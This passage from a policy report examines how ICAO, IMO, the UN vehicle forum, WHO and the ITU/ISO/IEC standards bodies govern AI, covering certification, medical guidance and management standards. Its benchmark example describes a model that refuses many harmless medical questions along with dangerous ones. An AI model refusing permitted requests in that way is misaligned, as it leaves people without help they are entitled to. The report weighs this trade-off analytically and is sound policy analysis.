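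Governments can also act without an audit. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the EU followed a day later. The United States, whose regulator had certified the aircraft, waited until 13 March. ICAO had no power to order the groundings. Boeing had told the US regulator too little about the flight-control software involved in the crashes, even though the regulator had supervised the company for decades.

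ICAO's members get access to foreign airports, which every country with an airline needs. Cihon and colleagues think a central body needs to offer this kind of exclusive benefit. An AI developer can sell to foreign customers over the internet without such access, so a body for frontier AI modelled on ICAO would need some other privilege that governments could withhold.

### What ICAO has done about AI

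Several governments submitted papers on AI to ICAO's 2025 Assembly in Montreal. Singapore and Thailand, with support from Canada, China and South Korea, wanted ICAO to lead in studying and standardising safety uses of AI and to begin work on basic guidance. In their paper, Singapore and Thailand warned that oversight becomes harder when AI runs on "probabilistic or opaque logic". Saudi Arabia proposed that ICAO use AI to develop its own standards faster.

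These papers led to very few rules. In ICAO's *Report of the Executive Committee on Agenda Item 20* (2025), some states caution that a regulatory framework would be premature and that ICAO should first settle on a strategic vision. The committee left the next step to the Council, depending partly on whether members would provide money beyond the regular budget. It also chose not to name any particular technology in its resolution on innovation, so that the text would not need constant amending. The resolution therefore never mentions AI, and none of the 32 resolutions listed in ICAO's *Resolutions Adopted by the Assembly* (2025) has AI in its title. The Assembly did endorse an AI task force, but for aviation security, meaning protection against hijacking and sabotage, rather than for airworthiness.

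In November 2026 governments again asked ICAO to act on AI, when a worldwide conference gave it the job of writing risk-based guidance with human oversight (Gibertini, 2026, *ICAO Hosts Air Transport Conference, Elects New Council Members*). The conference covers the economics of air transport, such as consumer protection and airline access to markets, and had last met thirteen years earlier. In October, ICAO's Legal Committee had confirmed that ICAO still needed to work on how the Chicago Convention applies to aircraft without a pilot on board (Thome, 2026, *ICAO prepares international legal framework for transformative changes in civil aviation*). So by late 2026 ICAO had a security task force, a request for guidance and a legal study, but no standard on AI.

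Caution is defensible when a technology changes this quickly, because a standard can take years to revise. But ICAO's experience with remotely piloted aircraft, a simpler problem because a human still flies them from the ground, suggests that even an adopted rule may take years to apply. Changes to the annex on aircraft operations took legal effect in July 2024, and states were to apply them from November 2026. IFATCA reports that the Air Navigation Commission agreed to defer that date to November 2030 because companion rules on traffic management, collision avoidance and radio control links were not ready. An AI standard would probably depend on other annexes in the same way.

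### Why certifiers struggle with learned systems

To get conventional flight software certified, engineers write down what it must do, break this into detailed requirements, link each piece of code to a requirement and test it. The worse the consequences of a failure, the more evidence they must supply. For the most critical software, their tests must also exercise every decision in the code. An inspector who wants to know why the software lowered the aircraft's nose can, in principle, trace that action back to a written requirement.

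Suppose a neural network has to recognise runways in camera images. Engineers use machine learning for this because nobody can write a complete description of what a runway looks like in all weathers. Training adjusts millions of numbers together, and no single number corresponds to a requirement. Checking that the tests ran all the code also does little to help, because the network performs nearly the same arithmetic on every image. A handful of tests could run all the code and still leave almost every possible image untried.

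A learned system lacks most of the records that trace conventional software to its requirements, and more testing cannot make up for this. By convention, a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone, a system would have to run without failure for about three billion hours (three divided by the failure rate). A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying day and night would need 34 years. Nobody tests conventional software for that long either, but certifiers accept it because it has those records.

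Engineers can partly solve these problems by freezing a network after training, restricting it to conditions that its training data covered, and adding a simple conventional program that overrides it when its output looks dangerous. Researchers have also proved properties of collision-avoidance networks with a few hundred artificial neurons each. A general-purpose model is much harder to certify because it has billions of adjustable numbers and accepts almost any input, and its developer may not reveal the training data.

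Regional and national regulators have had to work on AI without an ICAO standard. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a roadmap in 2020, guidance in 2021 and 2024, and its first formal regulatory proposal in November 2025. EASA distinguishes AI that assists a human, AI that works in a team with a human, and AI that acts largely on its own. Its main idea is "learning assurance", in which part of the evidence for a system comes from its data rather than its code. A developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the training data represent them, and tests the result on separate data. The 2024 guidance excluded systems that keep learning in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap also treats systems that stop learning before use separately from those that do not.

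The industry is still working out the technical detail. A working group of EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, was presenting its AI work at a trade event in June 2026, according to the programme for *AI/ML and Autonomy in Avionics* (Avionics and Testing Innovations, 2026). CANSO, the association of air traffic service providers, has a programme for 2026 to 2028 on how AI in air traffic management can be "certified, governed and trusted". If EASA and the American regulator finish well before ICAO, other countries will most likely copy one of them, and ICAO may adopt rules already in use. That would spread expertise quickly, but it would give the countries that make aircraft most of the influence over the rules.

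### Ships and cars

Two other transport bodies moved faster in 2026. Both set goals for automated systems and left the operator or manufacturer to show that a system meets them, instead of trying to specify everything the system should do.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's specialised agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. Before that, according to gCaptain, such ships relied on experimental approvals and individual arrangements with the countries that registered them. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* says the code is meant to make remotely controlled and autonomous cargo ships as safe as conventional ones. PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026) reports that the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship even when not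 on board. This establishes who is accountable, but a master on shore may still be unable to understand an AI system's decision in time to correct it.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO)'s safety code for autonomous ships took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary. IMO planned to begin organising a period of practical experience in December 2026 and to resume work on a binding version in 2028. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) gives target dates of adoption by July 2030 and entry into force in January 2032. The existing treaty on safety at sea still binds these ships.

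For road vehicles, the UN Economic Commission for Europe's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving had failed, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two texts under separate treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, whose parties accept each other's vehicle approvals under the regulations they apply. The United States and China have not joined that agreement, but both belong to the 1998 agreement that covers the second text, a global technical regulation. A government that votes for a global technical regulation must put it through its own rule-making process but can still decline to adopt it.

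The technical content is similar. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the second text requires a manufacturer to have a safety management system, test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and write a safety case, a documented argument that the system can handle the whole task of driving. The manufacturer must then monitor its vehicles after sale. This is more realistic for learned systems than tracing every decision to a requirement. But it relies heavily on the manufacturer's own evidence, and a regulator with few AI specialists may not be able to tell whether a persuasive safety case is sound. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, calls the rules a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

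| Instrument | Legal force | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO standard on AI | Would bind states that do not notify a difference | None; governments have requested guidance |
| IMO code for autonomous ships | Voluntary | In effect since 1 July 2026; binding version planned for 2032 |
| UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving | Binding on states that apply it | Adopted; not yet in force, because parties have six months to object |
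| UN global technical regulation on automated driving | Governments that vote for it must consider it nationally | Adopted; needs national rules to take effect |

Aviation cannot simply copy the approach to cars. A fleet of driverless cars soon has many minor mishaps that its manufacturer can learn from, whereas airliners rarely fail and a single failure can kill hundreds of people. When a car company develops its own driving software, the regulator also has authority over the developer, because the company applying for approval trained the system. In aviation, the applicant and the developer may well be different companies.

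### An AI tool in a control tower

Suppose an AI company trains a general-purpose model that can process speech. A firm that equips control towers licenses the model, retrains it on recorded radio traffic and builds a tool that checks whether pilots repeat their instructions correctly. If a controller clears a flight to 5,000 feet and the pilot reads back 6,000, the tool sounds an alert.

The organisation that runs the tower must convince its national authority that the tool is safe. It can argue that the controller will still be listening, so a missed alert leaves the tower no worse off than before. The authority might answer that controllers could rely on the tool and listen less carefully. It can also ask how the tool copes with strong accents, poor reception and two pilots talking at once. The equipment firm will provide its retraining data and test results because it wants the sale.

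The AI company has not applied for any approval, holds no aviation certificate, and may be in another country. So the authority cannot easily find out what the original training data contained, or whether the model has a weakness that the equipment firm's tests missed.

ICAO's audit examines the tool even less directly. The auditors check whether the state has suitable laws, qualified inspectors and a procedure for approving changes to air traffic systems. They may review the file on this tool as a sample, but only to check whether the authority followed its procedure, not whether the model works. The state could do very well in the audit even if nobody outside the AI company understood the model.

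This matters most when many control towers use the same model. If the model tends to confuse similar numbers over a noisy channel, authorities in twenty countries might each record one or two odd incidents. Aviation is unusually good at sharing incident reports, so investigators might well find the pattern, but only after the model had been in use for some time.

Aviation regulators already supervise long supply chains, and they could refuse any tool whose supplier could not document the underlying model. The equipment firm could keep a frozen copy of the model so that the AI company's updates did not reach the tower. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on them. These measures would help, particularly in Europe. But an engine maker accepts intrusive supervision because its business depends on aviation, whereas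 a large AI company could decide that supplying control towers is not worth that supervision. The European duty also comes from AI law rather than aviation law, so it better supports regulating models directly than leaving the job to sector agencies.

ICAO's symposium in Dubai in February 2027 will discuss accountability where AI functions extend beyond the traditional boundaries of aviation regulation, according to *Save the Date* (Thome, 2026). The 2025 resolution on innovation also calls on governments to encourage innovators from outside the sector to take part in ICAO's work, although their participation is voluntary.

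### The four questions

1. ICAO's mandate does not reach the developer of a general-purpose model unless that company seeks an aviation approval itself. The same is true of IMO. The driving rules do reach a developer that is also the vehicle's manufacturer.

2. The United States and China both belong to ICAO and IMO. They also take part in the vehicle forum, but not in the 1958 agreement that contains its stronger rules.

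3. ICAO can bind states, subject to their right to notify differences, and it audits national authorities. Its members supply most of the enforcement by refusing flights. IMO's code for autonomous ships binds nobody yet. Regulation No. 185 will bind the states that apply it, whose own authorities will check the manufacturers.

4. ICAO's Assembly passed a resolution on innovation in 2019, and the organisation still has no standard on AI. At its usual pace, a standard proposed now would arrive around the end of 2028. IMO began reviewing its rules for autonomous ships in 2018, according to U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026), so it took eight years to produce a voluntary code and expects to need fourteen for a binding one. The vehicle forum set up its working party on automated vehicles in 2018, adopted a narrow rule on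 automated lane-keeping in 2020 and took until 2026 to cover fully driverless systems.

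## AI in health and the World Health Organization

Much like ICAO, the World Health Organization (WHO) can adopt regulations that bind every member state that does not opt out. It has not used that power for AI. Its publications on medical AI are advisory, and national regulators decide which products can be sold for medical use.

### The powers WHO has

WHO's constitution took effect in 1948. Burci and Nannini, in *The Office of the Legal Counsel of the World Health Organization*, describe WHO as the only global intergovernmental organisation with a specific public health mandate. Its members meet every year in the World Health Assembly, which can adopt treaties by a two-thirds majority. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, but every member must consider it within 18 months and explain any refusal.

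The Assembly also adopts the opt-out regulations, which the constitution limits to five subjects, including quarantine, the labelling of medicines, and standards for diagnostic procedures used internationally. Finally, the Assembly can make recommendations, which members are free to ignore.

Software that reads X-rays might count as a diagnostic procedure, so the WHO could conceivably adopt a regulation requiring states to check such software on local patients. Training a general-purpose model would be much harder to fit into any of the five subjects the WHO can regulate.

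WHO has seldom made binding law. According to a lecture published by the Bibliotheca Alexandrina, it produced one significant regulation, on the international spread of disease, and one treaty, on tobacco, in its first 60 years. WHO's guidance on AI is weaker than a formal recommendation, because its staff and outside experts wrote it and the Assembly did not vote on it. That made it quicker to produce and allowed the experts to be blunt about technology companies, but no government has committed to following it.

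### What WHO asks of developers and governments

In September 2019, WHO appointed an expert group on the ethics and governance of AI for health. The group deliberated for 18 months, according to WHO's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health*, and its first guidance appeared in June 2021. The guidance set out six principles: autonomy, safety and well-being, transparency, accountability, equity and sustainability. A second publication, in October 2023, was mainly for regulators. It contains 18 recommendations on six topics, according to Baker McKenzie's *Key considerations for regulation of artificial intelligence for health*.

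The third, WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), covers large multimodal models, which can take in several kinds of data, such as text and scans. It treats them as general-purpose models.

| Guidance | What developers should do | What governments should do |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics (2021) | Make systems transparent and intelligible | Require impact assessments with independent audits; demand evidence from randomised trials |
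| Regulation (2023) | Document development; state the intended use; test on outside data | Check safety and data quality before release; protect privacy |
| Large multimodal models (2024) | Disclose training data; involve patients and clinicians in design; try to foresee side effects | Give a regulator the job of approving models for medical use; audit early development; require independent audits after large-scale release |

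The 2024 guidance distinguishes between the developer that trains a model, the provider that adapts it into a medical product, and the deployer that uses it, such as a hospital. WHO argues that providers and deployers cannot bear all the responsibility, because they took no part in training the model and may not understand its limits. It notes that several of the largest technology companies had been lobbying officials to regulate applications instead of the underlying models.

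WHO makes no recommendation on whether governments should assess every general-purpose model or only the largest, although this is the most important question for a model used in many sectors. Its experts reasonably worried that assessing every model could entrench the biggest companies, since others might be unable to afford to comply.

WHO calls on governments to set "appropriate, enforceable standards" together, with poorer countries taking part. It mentions proposals for a shared research laboratory and for a framework like the one for nuclear weapons, but does not choose between them or put itself forward as the body to govern AI risks.

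There is little evidence of how far governments have followed the guidance, and the best of it comes from one region. WHO/Europe's *Is your doctor’s AI safe?* (2025) presents a survey of 50 of the 53 member states in its region, which includes Central Asia. Four had a national strategy for AI in health and seven were preparing one, according to Ahram Online's *Stronger safeguards needed as AI healthcare grows in Europe* (2025). But nearly two-thirds of the region's countries were already using AI in diagnostics, and half had introduced chatbots for patients, according to Stanciuc's *WHO warns Europe’s AI health governance gap is becoming irreversible* (2026).

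Having a strategy is an imperfect measure of whether a government has taken up WHO's advice, because it could follow that advice through its medical device law instead. Liability standards are a more direct test. WHO raised the question of compensating patients in 2021, yet fewer than one in ten of the surveyed countries had them for AI in health. The News reports that 86% called legal uncertainty the main barrier to adopting AI, which suggests that many governments want rules they have not yet written.

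WHO's regional office for the Americas, PAHO, has tried to make such advice easier to apply. Its *AI-GUARD Tool*, developed with the Inter-American Development Bank, helps an organisation review the risks, oversight and possible bias of an AI project before the project starts. It is a self-assessment, so its value depends on how honestly the organisation answers.

### Who approves medical AI

A company that wants to sell AI for diagnosis must usually satisfy a medical device regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or China's National Medical Products Administration. In the EU, independent organisations designated by governments check most such products. Unlike WHO, regulators can demand evidence and order a product off the market. When WHO published its 2024 guidance, the FDA had already approved more than 500 AI models for clinical medicine, most of them for only one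 or two narrow tasks. The FDA's list passed 1,200 in 2025.

Regulators align their rules through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group founded in 2011. Its members include the regulators of the United States, China, the EU, Japan and Brazil, and WHO takes part as an observer. In January 2025 the forum published ten principles of good machine learning practice. Under these principles, manufacturers should use data that represent the intended patients, keep training and test data separate, test how well clinicians perform with the device, and monitor it after sale. The forum developed them from a similar list that American, British and Canadian regulators had issued more than three years earlier, in 2021.

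These principles are not binding, but the regulators who agreed on them also decide which products to approve, so a manufacturer that ignores them may struggle to get approval. The principles are general enough that two regulators could both follow them and still disagree about the same device.

Device regulators have also had to decide what happens when a manufacturer retrains a model. Under guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, a company can describe its planned changes and the tests each must pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. This approach suits a diagnostic model with one task much better than a general-purpose model, whose developer may change thousands of behaviours in a single update.

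The system works best for countries with strong regulators. WHO notes that regulating medicines already overwhelms agencies in poorer countries. It suggests that governments without a capable regulator use their purchasing contracts to demand audits and information about training data. These governments may also get help from the Global Initiative on AI for Health, which WHO runs with the International Telecommunication Union and the World Intellectual Property Organization. WebWire's *Advancing AI for health* reports that the initiative's priorities for 2026 and 2027 include guidance on evaluating AI and practical tools for regulators.

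### A model that misses some patients

Tuberculosis screening shows what health expertise adds to AI governance. In 2021 WHO recommended software as an alternative to human readers of chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 or over. A model trained mostly on patients without HIV could miss tuberculosis in people with advanced HIV, because their weakened immune systems often produce less of the lung damage that the model has learned to find.

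A clinic then uses the model to screen 1,000 people, of whom 40 have tuberculosis. Half of those 40 also have HIV. Based on the company's tests, the clinic expected the model to find 90% of cases, or 36. It finds 18 of the 20 cases without HIV but only 12 of the 20 with HIV, so the clinic misses ten sick people instead of four. The model also flags 96 of the 960 people without tuberculosis, and they go for a laboratory test.

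An AI specialist could discover that the model does worse at this clinic than in the company's tests. A tuberculosis specialist would know to compare patients by HIV status, and would have a better idea of what to do next. The clinic could lower the score at which the model flags a patient. If this raised the number of cases found from 30 to 35 but doubled the false alarms from 96 to 192, the clinic would need 101 more laboratory tests to find five more cases. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many tests the laboratory can run, how quickly untreated patients with HIV deteriorate, and whether asking about symptoms would find the same people more cheaply.

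WHO's guidance and the IMDRF principles both address this kind of failure. WHO wants audits after release to break down results by characteristics such as age, race and disability. The Global Initiative is exploring how to test models on real patient data without the data leaving the hospitals that hold it. WebWire reports that one lesson from projects submitted to the initiative was that AI has value only when a health system can turn its results into timely diagnosis and treatment.

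This is a strong argument for keeping medical decisions with health bodies, but a weaker one against a central AI body. A central body could require developers to test their models on different groups of people and let health agencies choose the groups.

### Medical advice from a general chatbot

Suppose one of the ten patients the clinic missed goes home and asks a general chatbot about a persistent cough. The chatbot suggests bronchitis and says there is no need to see a doctor. This advice could do as much harm as the clinic's mistake, but the company behind the chatbot may never have applied for a device regulator's approval.

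Device law depends heavily on a product's intended purpose, which the manufacturer largely defines. WHO quotes one regulator's view that general-purpose models are "unlikely to qualify as medical devices" if their developers make no medical claims. It also cites legal analysis that chatbots giving medical advice probably count as devices under EU and US standards, but that current ones would be unlikely to meet the requirements. The two views differ over whether a product's classification should depend on the company's description or the product's behaviour.

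Companies have good reason to prefer the first view. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which can connect to a user's medical records, and said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. By OpenAI's count, more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health. The same month, the FDA revised its guidance to leave more wellness products and software that supports clinical decisions outside active regulation.

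WHO suggests that developers who do not want their models used for health could block medical questions or attach clear warnings. But blocking would deprive people who have no doctor of information that is often useful, and users can easily ignore a warning. Governments could instead use consumer protection law, which applies whether or not a chatbot counts as a medical device. That would help against misleading claims, but a consumer agency would still need medical experts to judge the chatbot's advice.

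A health regulator could widen its definition of a medical device to include general chatbots. It would then be assessing a model that people mostly use for other things, and its approval would be little evidence that the model was safe for writing software or advising a bank. If every sector regulator did this, the developer would face many separate assessments of one model.

### Membership, money and speed

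The United States, which had been WHO's largest contributor, left on 22 January 2026, a year after giving notice. In May 2025 the World Health Assembly approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, 21% less than WHO had first proposed. WHO then planned to cut more than a fifth of its staff. China pledged $500 million over five years.

WHO has continued its work on AI. In September 2026, it published recommendations on the ethical review of health research that involves AI (WHO, 2026). The Global Initiative met the same month in Hangzhou, China, with more than 700 participants from 41 countries. But helping dozens of health ministries to test software and train inspectors would cost far more than publications and meetings, and the budget cuts make such help harder to provide.

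The American withdrawal from WHO has less effect on medical device rules, because the FDA works with other regulators through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), which is separate from WHO. The withdrawal would matter much more for a binding WHO rule on AI, because the rule would not apply to the United States, which has most of the leading developers.

The Pandemic Agreement gives an idea of how long such a rule might take. Governments decided in December 2021 to negotiate it, missed their May 2024 deadline, and adopted it in May 2025, after almost three and a half years. States still could not sign it until they had agreed on an annex about sharing pathogen samples and the resulting benefits, such as vaccines. The Assembly asked for that annex by May 2026. The agreement also needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

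At that pace, talks on an AI treaty that began in January 2027 would produce a text in mid-2030. Talks on a treaty limited to diagnostic software might go faster, since they would avoid the disputes over vaccines and patents that slowed the pandemic talks. But the pandemic talks began while COVID-19 was still killing people every day, and governments may feel less urgency about medical software.

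WHO regulations can be quicker than treaties because countries don't have to ratify them. WHO's members began negotiating changes to the International Health Regulations in late 2022 and adopted them in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The United States used its right to reject them.

### The four questions

1. WHO's advice is addressed to developers of general-purpose models, but WHO has no authority over them. Device regulators do have authority over companies, though usually only when a company offers a product for a medical purpose.

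2. China is a member of WHO and the United States no longer is. Both countries' regulators belong to the IMDRF.

3. WHO can bind states that accept a treaty or do not opt out of a regulation, but it has done neither for AI and does not inspect AI products. The IMDRF cannot bind its members. They can enforce their own device laws, including by keeping products off the market.

4. WHO took 21 months to go from appointing its expert group to publishing its first guidance, and its guidance on large multimodal models came about 14 months after ChatGPT's release. It has no binding rule on AI. The IMDRF published definitions for machine-learning devices in 2022 and its principles in 2025.

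## The International Telecommunication Union and technical standards

ICAO and WHO each deal with AI in one field, whereas a technical standard can apply in many, because it describes how to build, test or manage a kind of system wherever people use it. Three organisations in Geneva write most of the formal international standards for AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN specialised agency with governments as its members. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private federations of national standards organisations that run a joint committee on AI. All three organisations' AI standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

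### What ITU controls

Countries founded ITU in 1865 to coordinate telegraph signals between them. Its strongest powers today concern radio. Governments have agreed by treaty which parts of the radio spectrum serve which purposes, and they register satellite orbits through ITU. *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (Alexander, 2026) describes how a 12-member board interprets these binding rules and settles disputes over them. States mostly obey because if two neighbours broadcast on the same frequency, their signals interfere and neither gets a clear one.

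ITU's telecommunication standards, called Recommendations, are voluntary. But phones from a manufacturer that ignores them may not connect to other companies' networks, so these standards need little outside enforcement. AI safety standards lack this advantage, because a model whose developer skipped a safety test will still work with everyone else's software.

ITU became the UN's main host for discussions on AI by organising conferences. It held its first AI for Good summit in 2017. Because a conference requires no regulatory power, ITU could invite agencies from every field without claiming authority over their work. According to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), more than 50 UN partners now support AI for Good, and over 11,000 people from 169 countries attended the 2025 summit and a UN meeting held alongside it. ITU also compiles the UN's catalogue of AI projects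 and, with UNESCO, leads the working group through which more than 60 UN bodies coordinate their work on AI.

### The dispute over its mandate

ITU's highest decision-making body, the Plenipotentiary Conference, adopted a resolution on AI five years after the summits began. *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (ITU, 2022) directs ITU to stay "within its mandate and core competencies". Under the resolution, ITU's AI work should help build the networks AI needs and use AI to make networks more efficient. A resolution on standards (ITU, 2024) likewise covers AI "in support of" telecommunications and information technology.

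The term "information and communication technology" can be read broadly enough to include AI, since an AI model is software that runs on computers and people usually reach it through a network. ITU's *Resolutions and Recommendations* (2024) entitles the standards sector to study economic and policy issues in this field as well as technical ones. In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, Rhodes and Kemp (2024) accept that there are legal arguments for extending ITU's mandate to many AI systems. However, they think such an extension is politically unlikely because governments have already resisted a larger role for ITU in running the internet.

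ITU's AI work already goes well beyond networks. It has adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models, which are large models that developers build other products on. It trains officials in AI governance and helped lead the drafting of a statement on children's rights and AI. In November 2026, ITU and the presidency of that year's climate summit launched a pledge on AI's climate footprint.

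The United States helped propose the 2022 resolution but tried to narrow it in 2026. CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an opinion article by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski, reports that the American draft replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The draft also removed references to shared concerns and would prohibit ITU from supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics. Five other proposals, including one from the Arab states and one from China, India and Vietnam, were more modest.

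The United States objected to international authority over AI, not to ITU itself. In February, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios had said "we totally reject global governance of AI", as Common Dreams reported. But the United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) asked for no change to ITU's constitution, and Washington supported the re-election of ITU's American secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin.

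The conference met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of ITU's 194 member states attended and 158 signed the final texts. Governments agreed to expand ITU's work on AI, according to Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026). The agreed priorities listed in Gibson's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) include secure and interoperable use of AI, support for international standards, and help for developing countries to build skills.

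ITU restricted access to the provisional final texts, so it is not publicly known whether the American prohibition survived the negotiations. The published priorities do not mention AI regulation or ethics. But the 2022 resolution gave ITU no role in either, so the omission is weak evidence that the United States got what it wanted. The priorities give ITU no authority over AI developers.

### How the standards bodies agree on a text

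Study groups of governments and companies draft ITU standards. Once a group considers a technical draft ready, members have four weeks to comment, and the draft can become a Recommendation within about two months if nobody raises a serious objection. Drafts that affect regulation or policy take a slower route. ITU consults governments for about three months, and at least 70% of those that reply must agree to consider the draft at the next meeting, where any government present can block it. A standard on how much risk an AI model may pose would probably have to take this route.

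Under the fees in force before the Doha conference, a large company paid at least 31,800 Swiss francs a year for full membership of ITU's standards sector. Universities in rich countries paid an eighth of that. Members also cover their own travel and staff time.

The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, known as SC 42, works through national standards organisations, such as ANSI in the United States and SAC in China. Each country has one vote. To start a project, two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must approve it, and at least five must supply experts. The experts negotiate a draft over several rounds of comments. To pass, the draft needs support from two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. If 30 participating countries vote, eight can block a standard. The process usually takes about three years.

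ISO and IEC do not pay the experts. Most work for companies that treat the time as part of their job. A charity that sends someone to two one-week meetings a year for three years loses six weeks of that person's work, not counting travel or drafting between meetings.

### ISO/IEC 42001, from proposal to certificate

The joint committee's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. The committee took up the project in 2020 and built on ISO's common template for management standards, which ISO also uses for quality and information security. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared.

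A company that wants a certificate for a chatbot it sells to banks first decides which products and departments the certificate will cover. It must then write an AI policy, assess the risks, and consider how the chatbot could affect customers and society. The standard lists 38 controls, such as keeping records of training data and telling users how to report problems. The company applies the controls it considers relevant and must justify leaving out the rest. It must also audit itself and correct any failures it finds.

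An outside certification firm then checks the documents, interviews staff and looks for evidence that they follow the procedures. The firm, not ISO, issues the certificate, which normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. In 2025 ISO and IEC added a standard for the certification firms, because an auditor who knows only information security might not recognise a poor AI risk assessment.

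The auditor does not retest the model. If the company concluded in its own assessment that a 2% rate of wrong answers about loans was acceptable, the auditor would check how it reached that figure and whether it monitors the rate, but the standard sets no maximum. ICAO's audits of national authorities have a similar limit.

Unlike ICAO's audits, this standard can apply directly to the developer of a general-purpose model. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification. Certification is useful evidence that a frontier developer has procedures and follows them. It is much weaker evidence that the developer's next model will be safe, because the company sets its own level of acceptable risk and can be wrong about what the model can do.

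### When voluntary standards become hard to avoid

The simplest way to make a standard binding is to write it into a contract. If a government or a bank buys AI only from certified suppliers, a company without a certificate loses the sale. This works well where the buyer has a choice of suppliers, but a small country that needs one of the few frontier models has much less power to insist on certification.

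Laws can also refer to standards. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, named ISO/IEC 42001 as one framework companies could use to show that they manage risk responsibly. The EU goes further: the European Commission asks European standards organisations to write standards for a law, and a company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. Companies can prove compliance in other ways, but these usually cost more and are less certain. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice treated such standards as part of EU law and ruled that the public should have access to them.

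ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the EU's AI Act well enough to be used alone. It lets an organisation manage risks according to its own objectives, whereas the Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and rights. European standards organisations therefore began writing a separate quality management standard. Relying on standards can also delay a law that has already passed. The same organisations missed an April 2025 deadline for the standards the Act needed, and that November the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk AI, partly because the standards were not ready.

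Trade rules add to the pressure to follow international standards, because they generally require governments to base technical regulations on them where suitable ones exist. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Philippe Metzger, who heads the IEC, says that standards also bring companies credibility and access to markets, and make them "more bankable".

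### Technical choices that are also political

Engineers from large companies belong in this work because they know what developers can measure and build, but they also have an interest in standards that match what their employers already do. Giving each country one vote only partly limits their influence, since a multinational's employees can join several national delegations. Companies are also represented on the AI for Good Global Commission, which ITU helped to launch in July 2026. Its members include executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE but no one from civil society or academia, as critics complained in an open letter. The commission cannot make rules, so its membership matters less than who drafts the standards.

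The choice of a safety benchmark shows why it matters who drafts technical standards. Suppose a test gives two models 100 dangerous requests and 100 harmless medical questions. Model A refuses more of the dangerous requests than Model B, but it also refuses more of the harmless questions.

| | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless questions answered | Score with equal weights | Score if danger counts triple |
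|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 80 | 87.5% | 91.25% |
| Model B | 85 | 97 | 91% | 88% |

Model B wins with equal weights, and Model A wins if dangerous requests count three times as much. Measurement can't settle which weighting is right, because that depends on how one compares failing to answer a patient with answering a criminal. A doctor in a country with few clinics might well choose differently from a security official.

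States compete to make these choices too. ITU adopted its benchmarking standard, F.748.44, in March 2025, and Stokel-Walker reports that the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads the effort to turn it into a testing system. Chinese experts also lead ITU's new group on embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other physical machines. Alexander welcomes the wins by candidates from democracies for ITU's top posts in Doha, but study groups, not those officials, write the standards, and Western companies that stay away leave the drafting to those who attend.

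This is a good argument for widening participation and leaving questions about rights to legislatures. It is a weaker argument against standards, because a developer without a standard still has to choose a weighting and may never publish it.

### Coordination without a coordinator

After governments declined to create a UN office to coordinate AI standards, the standards organisations continued to coordinate among themselves. ITU, ISO and IEC already worked together through the World Standards Cooperation partnership. They have since created an AI standards exchange database, which lists more than 800 standards and technical publications from the three organisations and IEEE, an engineers' association. They also meet at an annual summit, which adopted the Seoul Statement on developing AI standards in December 2025.

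ITU, ISO and IEC jointly developed JPEG AI, a system for compressing images, and a wider group has published two papers on standards for detecting deepfakes. Committees can also search a database for existing standards before starting new ones. But no organisation has to withdraw a standard because another has published something similar, and each has members who want their own project to continue.

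There is no good evidence yet that duplication has fallen. ITU's 2026 report to its governing council counts more than 470 AI standards and related publications, published or in development, but does not give the number that overlap with other organisations' work. The number of AI projects in the UN catalogue rose from 406 in 2024 to 729 in 2025, which could reflect useful new work, more duplication or better reporting. In 2025 ITU had to carry out a review to map its own AI activities and consider which to expand, keep or end. It found more than 100. A better test of duplication would be to count each year how many organisations have separate standards for one subject, such as the security of AI agents, and check whether a company can satisfy them all with the same evidence.

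### The four questions

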